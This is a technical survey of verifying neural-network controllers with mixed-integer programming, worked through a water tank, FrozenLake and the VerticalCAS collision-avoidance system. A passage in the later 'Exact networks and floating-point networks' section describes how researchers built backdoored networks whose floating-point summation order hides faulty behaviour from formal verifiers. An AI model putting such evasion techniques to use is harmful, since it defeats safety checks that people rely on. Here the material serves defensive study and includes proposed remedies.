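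Encoding a policy that picks the highest-scoring action takes one more binary variable per action. Exactly one of these variables is 1, and the action it selects must score at least as high as every other. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a candidate for a maximum, here an action's score, can be left out if its upper bound is no higher than another candidate's lower bound.

### One program for the whole property

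Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to combine these blocks. The first, the monolithic encoding, translates the negated property into a single program. It starts with variables x for the initial state and works inward through the formula:

- An atom becomes one linear constraint on the current state.
- For "φ and ψ", the program contains the constraints for both parts.
- For "φ or ψ", a binary variable works as a switch. If it is 1, the constraints for φ apply, and if it is 0, those for ψ apply.
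- For EX φ, the program gets variables y for the next state and b switches, exactly one of which is 1. If switch i is 1, C_i(x, y) applies, so y is the i-th successor. One copy of the constraints for φ, applied to y, is enough.
- For AX φ, the program gets b next states, y_1 to y_b, with C_i(x, y_i) for each. Every one of them must satisfy φ, so each needs its own copy of the constraints for φ.

A switched constraint can be written as a linear one. If a level v is never below 1, the constraint v ≥ 3.4 − 2.4(1 − δ) requires v ≥ 3.4 when δ is 1 and has no effect when δ is 0. Each copy of a network needs its own variables, because the network's neurons generally have different outputs in different states.

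In the tank, let y be the level after one step and v the level after two. The neuron's first input is x − 2, which is between −1 and 0, so the neuron outputs 0 and the policy drains nothing. The level y is therefore either x or x + 1, which puts it between 1 and 3. The second input, y − 2, is between −1 and 1, so this time the neuron needs a binary variable δ. With r for the neuron's second output, the whole program is:

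- 1 ≤ x ≤ 2
- y = x + w, where w is 0 or 1
- r ≥ 0, r ≥ y − 2, r ≤ δ and r ≤ y − 2 + (1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1
- v = y − 0.5r + w′, where w′ is 0 or 1
- v ≥ 3.4

With only two successors, a single binary variable per step can select between them.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. If δ is 0, then r = 0 and y is at most 2, so v is at most 3, which is too low. So δ must be 1, which gives r = y − 2 and v = 0.5y + 1 + w′. Without rain in the second step, v is at most 2.5, so v can reach 3.4 only if it rains in that step and y is at least 2.8. This requires rain in the first step too, and a starting level of at least 1.8. One solution is x = 2, y = 3 and v = 3.5, so the property is false, and the run 2, 3, 3.5 is a counterexample.

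If the limit were 3.6 instead, y would have to be at least 3.2, which is impossible. The program would have no solution, so the property would hold for all of the infinitely many starting levels.

### Why safety is the cheap case

The size of the program depends on which temporal operators remain after negation. Each EX adds b sets of successor constraints but only one copy of the rest of the formula, so k nested steps need k·b sets. Akintunde and colleagues give the total size as O(k·b·|S|), where |S| is the size of the system's description. Each AX copies the rest of the formula b times, so the bound becomes O(k·b^k·|S|). With b = 3, ten nested EX operators need 30 sets of successor constraints, while ten nested AX operators need 88,572, of which 3^10 = 59,049 are for the last step.

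Since negation swaps A and E, the program stays small for properties with only A operators, such as AG^k safe and AF^k goal, but it can grow exponentially for properties that contain E, such as EF^k goal.

The number of closed-loop steps in the translation also depends on how the safety property is written. Translating the negations of the ten requirements in AG^10 safe one by one takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps. The equivalent nested formula, AX^1 (safe and AX^1 (safe and …)), takes ten.

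An example of a property with E is that, from every starting level, it must be possible for the tank to be below 1.8 metres after two steps. The formula is EX^2 ((1) < 1.8), and its negation is AX^2 ((1) ≥ 1.8). The program must now include all four combinations of rain and require a final level of at least 1.8 for each. It has a solution whenever x is at least 1.8, for example 1.9. The counterexample is the starting level together with all four runs from it, because no single run could show that a low level is impossible.

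Akintunde and colleagues report the sizes of their programs for VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system. VerticalCAS has nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each. At four constraints per neuron, one copy of the policy needs 3,600. The single program for one step has 3,190 constraints, and each further step adds about 3,780, up to 22,116 for six steps. The tool therefore seems to encode the policy once per step instead of repeating it for each of the three successors. This is valid because the action is the same whichever successor follows.

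Even with this saving, a formula with ten nested AX operators would need a copy of the policy for each of the 29,524 states in the first ten levels of the tree. At 3,600 constraints per copy, the program would have more than 100 million constraints.

### One program for each choice

The second method, the compositional encoding, takes the choices out of the solver by creating a separate, simpler program for each alternative. The negated property is satisfiable if at least one of these programs has a solution. The following table gives the rules, where N is the number of programs that a formula produces.

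| Formula | Programs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | One program with one constraint | 1 |
| φ or ψ | The programs for φ and those for ψ | N(φ) + N(ψ) |
| φ and ψ | Every combination of a program for φ and one for ψ | N(φ) × N(ψ) |
| EX φ | Every program for φ, once with each C_i | b × N(φ) |
| AX φ | Every way to assign a program for φ to each of the b successors | N(φ)^b |

For the tank and the limit of 3.4 metres, there are four programs:

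| Rain in the two steps | Final level | Range | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, none | x | 1 to 2 | no |
| none, 1 metre | x + 1 | 2 to 3 | no |
| 1 metre, none | 0.5x + 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | no |
| 1 metre, 1 metre | 0.5x + 2.5 | 3 to 3.5 | yes, if x ≥ 1.8 |

None of the four programs needs a binary variable. Without rain in the first step, the level stays between 1 and 2 and the neuron is stably inactive. With rain, the level is between 2 and 3 and the neuron is stably active. The single program had to allow for both cases, so it needed δ.

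The programs are independent, so they can be solved in parallel. Akintunde and colleagues' tool, which Imperial College London distributes as VenMAS-ND (originally NANESVerify), runs eight solvers at once and stops as soon as one finds a solution. To prove the property, it has to show that none of the programs has a solution. For the VerticalCAS property AX^k (more than 100 feet apart), there are 3^k programs, or 729 for six steps. To limit the number of programs, the tool leaves an "or" between atoms to the solver.

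The individual programs are nearly as large as the monolithic one. For six steps of VerticalCAS, the largest has 21,198 constraints, only 4% fewer than the monolithic program, because both contain six copies of the policy. Splitting helps because each individual program follows a fixed sequence of successors, so it needs fewer switches and has tighter bounds on its states.

Akintunde and colleagues describe the number of programs as exponential in the number of nested steps. This is correct for nested EX operators, but the rule for AX can produce much faster growth. With b = 3, EX α gives 3 programs if α is an atom, AX EX α gives 3^3 = 27, AX AX EX α gives 27^3 = 19,683, and AX AX AX EX α gives about 7.6 trillion. The monolithic encoding represents this last formula as a single program with only 120 sets of successor constraints, so it is far better suited to such formulas.

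### Why tight bounds decide the speed

A MILP solver usually begins by solving the relaxation, an easier linear program in which each binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original program, which proves the property. If it has a solution in which some δ is a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one case with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1, then repeats the process for each. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes that the quality of the relaxation depends heavily on the bounds l and u.

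In the tank example, suppose the level after two steps must be above 0.5 metres. The property holds because the lowest possible level is 1 metre. To prove it, the solver has to show that v ≤ 0.5 is impossible.

With the bounds −1 and 1 on the neuron's second input, the relaxed constraints r ≤ δ and r ≤ y − 1 − δ imply r ≤ (y − 1)/2. The final level is then at least y − (y − 1)/4, which is never below 1. The relaxation therefore has no solution, so solving one linear program is enough to prove the property.

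Now suppose the encoding uses −100 and 100 as bounds. These are also correct, but the relaxation allows r to be as high as (y + 98)/2. At y = 1 this is 49.5, and the final level could be 1 − 24.75 = −23.75. Because the relaxation allows this level, which no real tank could produce, the solver has to examine δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately to rule out a violation. In a policy with hundreds of neurons, this extra work can multiply.

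Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to obtain bounds. It calculates the range of each neuron's input from the ranges of the previous layer's outputs, but *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) points out that these ranges become looser from layer to layer. Linear programming gives tighter bounds because it accounts for how the variables depend on each other, but it requires solving a separate linear program for each bound. The time spent on bounds can therefore exceed the time saved later. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) studies this trade-off.

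Tjeng and colleagues reduce this cost by using interval arithmetic first and linear programming only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. They measured the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits, checking whether small changes to an image could alter the result:

| Method | Seconds to compute bounds | Seconds to solve | Average cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 |
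| Linear programming for all bounds | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 |

In the last row, the bounds covered every valid image instead of only those close to the image being checked, and solving took about 700 times as long. The 1.49 seconds also exclude about an hour of initial work on bounds that could be reused for every image.

In a closed loop, loose bounds on one state also loosen the bounds on the network's next action and on every later state. Akintunde and colleagues start from the bounds on the initial states. They bound the neurons using symbolic linear relaxation, which tracks how each neuron depends on the network's inputs, and bound the other variables using interval arithmetic.

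The monolithic encoding has a weakness here because its bounds on the next state must cover all b successors. In FrozenLake, the agent can go from tile 1 to tile 1, 2 or 4, so the first, second and fourth of the state's nine numbers can each be 0 or 1. Because each number is bounded separately, the bounds also allow all three to be 1 at once, which would put the agent on three tiles. The compositional encoding gives each successor its own program, in which the tile is known exactly. Sometimes the bounds alone settle a program before a solver runs, as in the tank, where the ranges in the table rule out three of the four programs.

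Limits on a network's output can also tighten the bounds, as in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019). In the tank, a final level of at least 3.4 requires a level of at least 2.4 after the first step, since rain adds at most 1 metre. The neuron's second input is then at least 0.4, so the neuron is active and the single program no longer needs δ.

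### Continuous disturbances as free variables

Suppose the rain can add any amount from 0 to 1 metre. In the program, w and w′ then become real numbers between 0 and 1, and the solver can choose any values in that range when it searches for a safety violation, as in the model by Hosseini and colleagues. The highest possible final level is still 3.5, and a violation still requires a starting level of at least 1.8.

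This does not work if the negated property contains AX. In the earlier example, a level below 1.8 metres must be possible after two steps. A counterexample is a starting level from which the tank ends at 1.8 metres or more however much it rains. If w and w′ were free variables, the solver could choose x = 1 and 1 metre of rain in both steps, which gives a final level of 3 metres. It would wrongly report x = 1 as a counterexample, because without rain the tank stays at 1 metre.

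To rule out such answers, the encoding would generally need a copy of the constraints for each of infinitely many amounts of rain. In this tank, a single copy with w = w′ = 0 would be enough, because the lowest final level always occurs when there is no rain. In general, the worst disturbance is not known in advance, because it depends on the starting state and on how the policy reacts. When a property mixes the operators, the disturbance can still be a free variable at some steps. For example, the negation of AX^1 EX^1 φ begins with EX and continues with AX, so only the first disturbance can be a free variable.

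### How far the answers can be trusted

Akintunde and colleagues prove that, in both encodings, the constraints have a solution that starts in state s if and only if s satisfies the formula. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Each atom is equivalent to its constraint, and each rule preserves this equivalence when it combines smaller formulas into a larger one. The procedure is therefore sound and complete for bounded CTL. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer, and that answer is always correct.

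Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some questions unanswered, just as an incomplete one does. Allowing the complete verifier more time lets it answer more of them.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but Gurobi, the solver that Akintunde and colleagues use, works with floating-point numbers and accepts constraints violated by up to one millionth. Suppose the tank's limit were 3.5000005 metres. The highest possible level is 3.5 metres, so the property is true, but the solver could accept 3.5 as close enough to the limit and report a counterexample. An engineer can detect this error by replaying the run through the network and the environment. A rounding error that hides a real violation is harder to detect, because the solver reports that there is no solution and so returns no run to replay.

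Properties with non-strict inequalities need a similar allowance. Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing a requirement such as e ≥ c with e > c − ε, for a small positive ε. The new requirement is slightly weaker, so proving it does not rule out violations of the original by less than ε. An engineer who must prove the original requirement can check the stronger condition e > c instead, but this may raise a false alarm when e equals c.

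## Results on a grid world and an aircraft collision avoidance system

Akintunde and colleagues tested both encodings on FrozenLake and VerticalCAS in 2021 with VENMAS, the later version of their tool. They ran the tests on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, used Gurobi 9.1 as the solver, and stopped any check that took longer than an hour.

Every property in these tests contains only A operators, so its negation contains only E operators. For such properties, the monolithic program grows only linearly with the number of steps. The compositional part of VENMAS accepts only properties of this kind. The tests therefore give no evidence about properties that mix A and E, even though the ability to express them distinguishes bounded CTL from a logic of single paths.

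### A trained agent on the ice

The FrozenLake policy is a network with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each, and four outputs, one per direction. During training, an episode ended when the agent reached the goal or fell into a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

Akintunde and colleagues checked two properties for every k from 1 to 10. The safety property holds if the agent avoids both holes at each of the next k steps, however it slips. The arrival property also requires the agent to be on the goal tile at step k. VENMAS proved safety and refuted arrival for every k. The table gives some of the times in seconds, with the compositional programs processed one after another.

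| k | Safety, monolithic | Safety, compositional | Arrival, monolithic | Arrival, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 9.50 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 241.41 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 915.34 | 3.37 | 8.61 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3,476.08 | 10.33 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 9 | over an hour | 32.50 | 5.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 | over an hour | 111.22 | 30.97 | 0.38 |

Both methods quickly refute the claim that the agent is always on the goal tile at step k, because one run that is elsewhere at that step is enough. To prove safety, a method has to show that no run is unsafe, and the monolithic encoding is much slower at this than the other method from k = 6 onward.

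The cause is that the monolithic program's bounds on the next state are loose enough to allow the agent to be on several tiles at once. These are also the input bounds for the next copy of the network, so they loosen the bounds on its four direction scores. After a few steps, the solver has to split many neurons into cases to rule out runs that the real system cannot produce.

In the compositional programs, the bounds always identify a single tile. For the safety property, VENMAS discarded every program by comparing the bounds with the property, without needing the solver, so eight parallel workers were no faster than one. The time still roughly triples with each extra step, as the number of programs does.

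No policy could satisfy the arrival property, so its failure does not reveal a fault in the network. On tile 1, which is in the corner, moving left or up leaves the agent where it is, and whichever direction it chooses, at least one of these moves remains possible. The agent can therefore stay there for any number of steps.

The safety proof for k = 7, however, establishes safety for all time. A shortest run into a hole never visits the same tile twice, and only seven tiles are not holes, so such a run takes at most seven steps. An engineer could reach the same conclusion by running the network once on each of the nine tiles and listing the possible successors. FrozenLake is a good test of whether the tool gives correct answers, but a weak test of how it handles problems that need a solver.

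Training episodes ended at the goal, so the agent got no feedback on what to do there, but runs in the model continue from the goal (tile 9) with whatever direction the network outputs. This is harmless in FrozenLake because every direction is safe on that tile. In another system, a checker could report a violation that begins only after the agent has finished its task.

### The aircraft model

VerticalCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied it by combining bounds on the system's dynamics with existing network verifiers. Akintunde and colleagues turned it into a NANES whose state has four components:

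- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, in feet
- v, the own aircraft's climb rate in feet per second, which is negative in a descent
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation
- the previous advisory, as a number from 1 to 9

Each of the nine networks, one per previous advisory, has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and takes h, v and τ as inputs. The new advisory can be "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", or one of six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum rate.

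If the climb rate already complies with the advisory, the pilot keeps it constant. Otherwise the pilot accelerates. For "do not descend", for example, the acceleration can be anything from g/4 to g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The model replaces this range with three values: 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73. With acceleration a, the state after one second is:

- h − v − a/2
- v + a
- τ − 1
- the new advisory

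The intruder flies level, starting between 129 and 133 feet below the own aircraft and 25 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The own aircraft descends toward it at one of twelve rates between 19.5 and 43.5 feet per second. The previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The property for step k is AX^k ((1) > 100 or (1) < −100), meaning that after k seconds the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot chooses.

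### Recomputing the counterexample

For a descent of 22.5 feet per second and k = 3, VENMAS returned a run that ends with h = −97.725, a climb rate of 1.65 and τ = 22. The networks advise a climb at every step, and the pilot always responds with the lowest acceleration, 8.05. Working backward from the final altitude gives a start at h = −129:

| Second | Climb rate | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22.5 | −129 |
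| 1 | −14.45 | −110.525 |
| 2 | −6.4 | −100.1 |
| 3 | 1.65 | −97.725 |

The starting state is in the initial set, at the edge of the range for h, so the equations of motion confirm the counterexample. The 2020 paper by Akintunde and colleagues gives −97.719 for the same run. With the same acceleration, the run would then have to start at −128.994, slightly outside the initial set. The verdict is the same, because both values are more than two feet inside the unsafe region.

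The violation occurs only if the pilot accelerates slowly. If the pilot chose the middle acceleration for all three seconds, the aircraft would still be 103.8 feet apart.

The same arithmetic explains other results. If the own aircraft starts with a descent of d feet per second and the pilot keeps accelerating upward at 8.05 feet per second squared, then h after k seconds is −129 + d·k − 4.025·k². At a descent of 19.5, h never rises above −106. The aircraft is in the unsafe region only at second 3 for a descent of 22.5, from second 2 to second 4 for 25.5, and from second 2 to second 5 for 28.5. Akintunde and colleagues report the same pattern, with four steps in the unsafe region at 28.5, fewer at lower rates and none at 19.5.

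The result for a single k applies only to that second. For a descent of 22.5, the property is true at k = 4 even though the aircraft was too close one second earlier. The aircraft keeps its distance for the whole ten seconds only if all ten properties hold, and they all hold only for the slowest descent.

A violation is also far from a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same time. In the counterexample, 22 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and 15 seconds are still left at k = 10. The tests therefore show that the aircraft can come too close in altitude for a few seconds. To find out whether they can still be too close when they lose horizontal separation, the check would have to cover about 25 steps, for which the compositional encoding could need 3^25, or about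 850 billion, programs.

### Why the monolithic encoding won this time

In contrast to FrozenLake, the monolithic method was usually the faster one for VerticalCAS. These are the times in seconds for k = 10:

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Monolithic | Compositional, sequential | Compositional, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.48 | 169.57 | 171.53 |
| 28.5 | 1.95 | 169.48 | 171.55 |
| 37.5 | 2.66 | 178.62 | 180.81 |
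| 39.0 | 67.79 | 987.33 | 563.37 |
| 40.0 | 1,761.43 | 3,183.62 | 2,167.44 |
| 40.5 | 1,552.48 | over an hour | 3,435.29 |
| 43.5 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |

For the aircraft system, the bounds stay tight even in a single program. Each check starts from one climb rate and a range of altitudes only four feet wide, and three similar accelerations lead to three similar states. A box around these states contains few impossible states, whereas a box around three tiles of a grid contains mostly impossible ones.

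Tight bounds also shrink the program. If the bounds imply that the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", VENMAS encodes only the network for that advisory, not the other eight. Knowing the new advisory narrows the range of accelerations, which narrows the range of next states, and so on.

The compositional method has to construct up to 59,049 programs for ten steps. Constructing them took about 170 seconds for each of the slower descents, although VENMAS then discarded them all without solving any. The monolithic method already had the advantage of starting from tight bounds, so the extra programs only added work.

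Checks become much harder at descent rates of about 39 feet per second or more. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that these cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. The bounds are looser there, so the solver has to do more work, and eight workers are then about twice as fast as one. In a few of these cases, the compositional method was faster than the monolithic one. At 39 feet per second and k = 9, it took 98 seconds in parallel, while the monolithic method took 228.

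The ranking was the opposite in 2020. The monolithic method took 23 seconds for three steps from a descent of 19.5 and did not finish four steps within two hours. In 2021, the same checks took 0.12 and 0.14 seconds. The computer and the solver were slightly newer, but most of the gain probably came from the better bounds and the omitted networks. This is a reason for caution about general claims that one encoding is faster, since the result depends on how well the tool can bound a particular system's states.

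### Feet per second or feet per minute

The paper describes the climbing advisories as "at least 1500 ft/s" and "at least 2500 ft/s". The unit is almost certainly wrong, because 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. Aviation usually gives climb rates in feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) is an ordinary climb for an airliner. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) repeat feet per second for the same benchmark in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

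The unit matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies with the advisory. From a descent of 22.5 feet per second, a pilot accelerating at g/3 reaches a climb of 25 feet per second in under five seconds. Reaching 1,500 feet per second would take well over two minutes, so the simulated pilot would never stop accelerating during a ten-second check.

The published counterexample is valid with either unit because its climb rate never exceeds 1.65. Verdicts for later seconds could differ, since the aircraft would move at different speeds under the two units and the networks would receive different inputs. It is unclear from the printed description which unit the code uses. A solver cannot detect an error like this because it analyses only the model it is given.

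### What the pilot model leaves out

In Julian and Kochenderfer's version, the pilot can choose any acceleration in the range, so the three values in the NANES are samples. Sampling is less risky for VerticalCAS than it was for the robot and the post. As long as the advisory and the range of accelerations stay the same, h after k seconds is a linear function of the pilot's choices. It reaches its extremes when the pilot always chooses the lowest acceleration or always chooses the highest, and the samples include both. After ten seconds, these extremes are at most 134 feet apart. The unsafe band is 200 feet deep, so if both extremes lie outside it, they are on the same side, and so is every value in between.

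The remaining risk is that an unsampled acceleration leads to a state in which the networks issue a different advisory, and the run then reaches states that no sampled run reaches. The negations of these properties contain only E operators, so VENMAS could have avoided this risk by treating the acceleration as a free variable between g/4 and g/3, as in the model by Hosseini and colleagues.

The assumption that the pilot responds at once has a much larger effect. Suppose the aircraft descends at 19.5 feet per second, the only rate that VENMAS found safe throughout, but the pilot takes one second to react. After two seconds, h is −129 + 39 − 4.025, or about −94, which is unsafe. Even if the aircraft starts at −133 and the pilot uses the highest acceleration, h is −99.4, which is still unsafe. With the delay, every starting point in the initial set becomes unsafe, whatever the pilot chooses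 afterward.

The model also samples the aircraft's state only once per second. If h starts at −129 with a descent rate of 21.7 and the lowest acceleration, h is −101.7 after two seconds and −100.1 after three, so both moments count as safe. Between them, however, h rises to about −99.8, which is unsafe. With a descent rate of 19.5, the true peak is −105.4, so the verdict for that rate is not affected.

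Even an exact solver cannot find any of these problems. An engineer can reduce them by adding possible delays to the transition function or by requiring a larger separation than is actually needed, but both changes make the system harder to prove safe.

### Exact networks and floating-point networks

VENMAS represents real numbers in double precision. The rounding and Gurobi's tolerance of one millionth are both negligible for the altitudes above, because even the narrow escape at second 2 from a descent of 22.5 has a margin of 0.1 feet by the earlier arithmetic.

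The choice of advisory is more sensitive to error, because a tiny error can change which advisory is selected when two have nearly equal scores. The aircraft then responds to a different instruction. A solver that works with a tolerance may explore the wrong advisory, and the computer on board may also select the wrong one.

Even if the solver were exact, its proofs might not hold for the network running on the onboard computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network as a function of real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs that the network produces on the hardware and software that run it.

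Their argument rests on the order of additions affecting the result in floating-point arithmetic. Double precision rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, so calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can change with the hardware or the software library, or even from one run to the next.

To show that this can defeat verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors. One detector neuron adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2^53. Computed from left to right, the sum is 512. If 2^53 is added first, rounding removes each 1, and the sum is 0. The rest of the network behaves normally when the sum is 512 and gives wrong answers when it is 0. Other detectors respond to easier changes of order, or to whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

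They put these detectors into a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. When a backdoor is active, accuracy falls to 0.11%. In one case, the same network on the same graphics processor had 0.11% accuracy when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 test images. All of them detected the easiest order-based backdoor, but none detected the precision-based backdoor or the one with 512 ones. MIPVerify, the MILP-based tool by Tjeng and colleagues, detected only the easiest of the four. The 512-ones backdoor never became active in the eight software and hardware settings that Szász and colleagues tried, so for that network the verifiers missed behavior that could occur in some other setting.

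Earlier attacks worked differently. Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and others that exploits numerical errors in the verifier's solver. It also defeated MIPVerify in their tests, but not verifiers that only propagate bounds. Another 2021 attack, by Jia and Rinard, requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision. A verifier with exact arithmetic would stop attacks on its solver, but it would still analyse the real-valued network instead of the deployed one.

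An attacker designed these networks, and the tests did not include VENMAS or any closed loop. An ordinary network has no neuron designed to magnify a rounding error, but Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers produced misclassified inputs just by reordering operations. VENMAS has the same weakness in principle, because it also encodes the real-valued network. In a closed loop, one changed advisory can affect all the later ones.

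### Proposed remedies

Szász and colleagues identify conditions under which a practically sound verifier is possible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier can calculate its bounds in exactly that order. They prove that interval arithmetic is then sound for the sums they study. However, the verification covers only one deployment, so changing the processor or the library means verifying again.

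If the order of addition can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order. Obvious candidates, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, do not always give the extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because it allows a firm bound on the rounding error. The verifier can add this bound to its calculation to cover every output the device might produce.

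The same idea would fit naturally into a non-deterministic model of a policy that chooses the highest score. If the rounding error in each score is at most ε, the deployed network can choose only advisories whose scores are within 2ε of the best. A model that allows all of these advisories includes every choice the deployed network can make. NANES requires the policy to choose one action, so the modeller would have to let the environment choose among them, which would increase the branching factor. The check could then give false alarms near the boundaries between advisories, but any proof would still hold despite the rounding.

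### The size of current benchmarks

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that verify closed loops with neural controllers. Its open-loop counterpart is VNN-COMP. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the 2026 closed-loop category had four entries (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. VENMAS had been entered in the past, but not in 2026.

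VerticalCAS is still one of the benchmarks, with the same nine networks of 100 hidden neurons. Of the three other benchmarks below, two need 50 decisions, compared with ten in the longest VENMAS checks:

| Benchmark | Controller | Time covered | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | five layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | 50 |
| Unicycle model of a car | one hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 seconds | 50 |
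| Cart with a rotating weight | three hidden layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | 10 |

The starting regions can be very small. In the unicycle benchmark, the car's position varies by only 0.05 in each direction and its speed by 0.01. The environment also adds a continuous disturbance of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues write that current methods still can't handle very large networks.

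The four tools handle more steps than VENMAS did because they solve a different problem. They calculate regions that contain every reachable state but may also include unreachable ones. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it confirms it by reachability analysis, and otherwise it tries to prove the property. Such a tool can end without an answer, whereas the MILP method always reaches one given enough time. The benchmarks test whether the system stays in a safe region or reaches a target within a time limit, and they do not include formulas that mix "all paths" with "some path".

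Even within the competition, tools do not always analyse the same system. The benchmarks specify that the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. Immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so its results are for continuous versions of the benchmarks. Both immrax and CROWN-Reach calculate network bounds with methods from the CROWN family, which Szász and colleagues showed are not practically sound in general.

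## Properties without a time limit and policies with memory

No algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit, because a NANES can simulate any computer program. Several methods still succeed on some systems and return "unknown" on the rest. They need a finite argument that covers infinitely many steps to prove such a property. To refute a claim that the agent eventually reaches its destination, they need a finite description of a run on which it never does.

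### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and every successor of each of its members. A run that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. If the set contains only safe states, every run is safe for ever.

In FrozenLake, the seven tiles that the agent can reach under the original example policy, {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9}, form an invariant that contains neither hole. Checking this requires examining each tile's successors once, without following any run.

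The set of all safe states is not always an invariant. For example, under the policy for the agent that cannot tell tile 2 from tile 4, tile 2 is safe but can lead to the hole on tile 3. Removing tile 2 leaves six safe tiles, which form an invariant. Finding an invariant often means removing safe states from which the system could reach an unsafe one.

Invariants also work with infinitely many states. In the tank example, the water level starts between 1 and 2 metres. The policy drains half of any water above 2 metres, and rain then adds 0 or 1 metre. The range from 1 to 4 metres is an invariant because the policy drains 1 metre when the level is 4 metres, rain adds back at most 1 metre, and no level in the range can lead to one below 1 metre. The water therefore never rises above 4 metres, however long it rains. A MILP solver can confirm this with a single copy of the policy by finding the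 highest and lowest levels that can follow a level in the range.

### Searching for an invariant

Hosseini and colleagues run two searches side by side. The first calculates where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on from the initial states. It stops when a step leads only to states that earlier steps already reached. The states found by then form the minimal invariant, because every invariant has to contain all reachable states. In FrozenLake, this search stops at the fifth step.

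The second search starts from every state in the state space, including those the system cannot reach, and calculates where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. These sets never grow, so if every state in the set for step t is safe, every run is safe from step t onward. The first search covers the earlier steps. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant.

Suppose the tank's walls are 10 metres high. The two searches then give the following highest levels, in metres:

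| Step | Starting between 1 and 2 | Starting anywhere from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 4.375 |

The first search never ends, because each step reaches a slightly higher level than the one before. The second proves at step 4 that the level never exceeds 4.5 metres. Neither search can prove a limit of exactly 4 metres, because the first column approaches 4 from below and the second from above, and neither reaches it. Yet a solver can check in one step that the range from 1 to 4 is an invariant.

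The second search works only if the system returns to safety from any state. If the agent can't leave FrozenLake's holes, they stay in the set at every step, so the search can't succeed. The first search works well on FrozenLake because the agent can reach only a few tiles.

Both searches can use bounds that are too wide. An invariant may contain unreachable states, so a proof remains valid if the calculated sets are larger than the real ones. A refutation does not remain valid, because the violation may lie in states the system cannot reach. With exact sets, the stopping test for the first search is harder to encode, because the solver must show that a state differs from the end of every shorter run, and there are infinitely many such runs. AX creates the same obstacle when disturbances are continuous. Hosseini and colleagues give the test as one line of pseudocode.

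Their printed algorithm also checks safety only from step 1 onward. An engineer who uses it has to check the initial states separately.

### Checking a proposed invariant in parts

If an engineer can guess an invariant, the remaining task is to check that it is closed under transitions. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) found in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that a general-purpose solver handles this check only for small networks. But verifiers built for networks cannot handle the environment's transition relation. Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the check between the two tools.

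A condition called a bridge links the two parts. The network verifier shows that whenever the state is in the proposed invariant, the state and the network's output satisfy the bridge. The other solver shows that whenever the bridge holds, the environment's next state is in the invariant.

Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and should count up to 3, then return to 0. The network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. The proposed invariant is that the counter lies between 0 and 3. A bridge that mentions only the output, "−1 or 1", is too weak because it would allow an output of −1 at 3, which leads to 4. The bridge has to connect outputs to states, as in "−1 at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 at 3".

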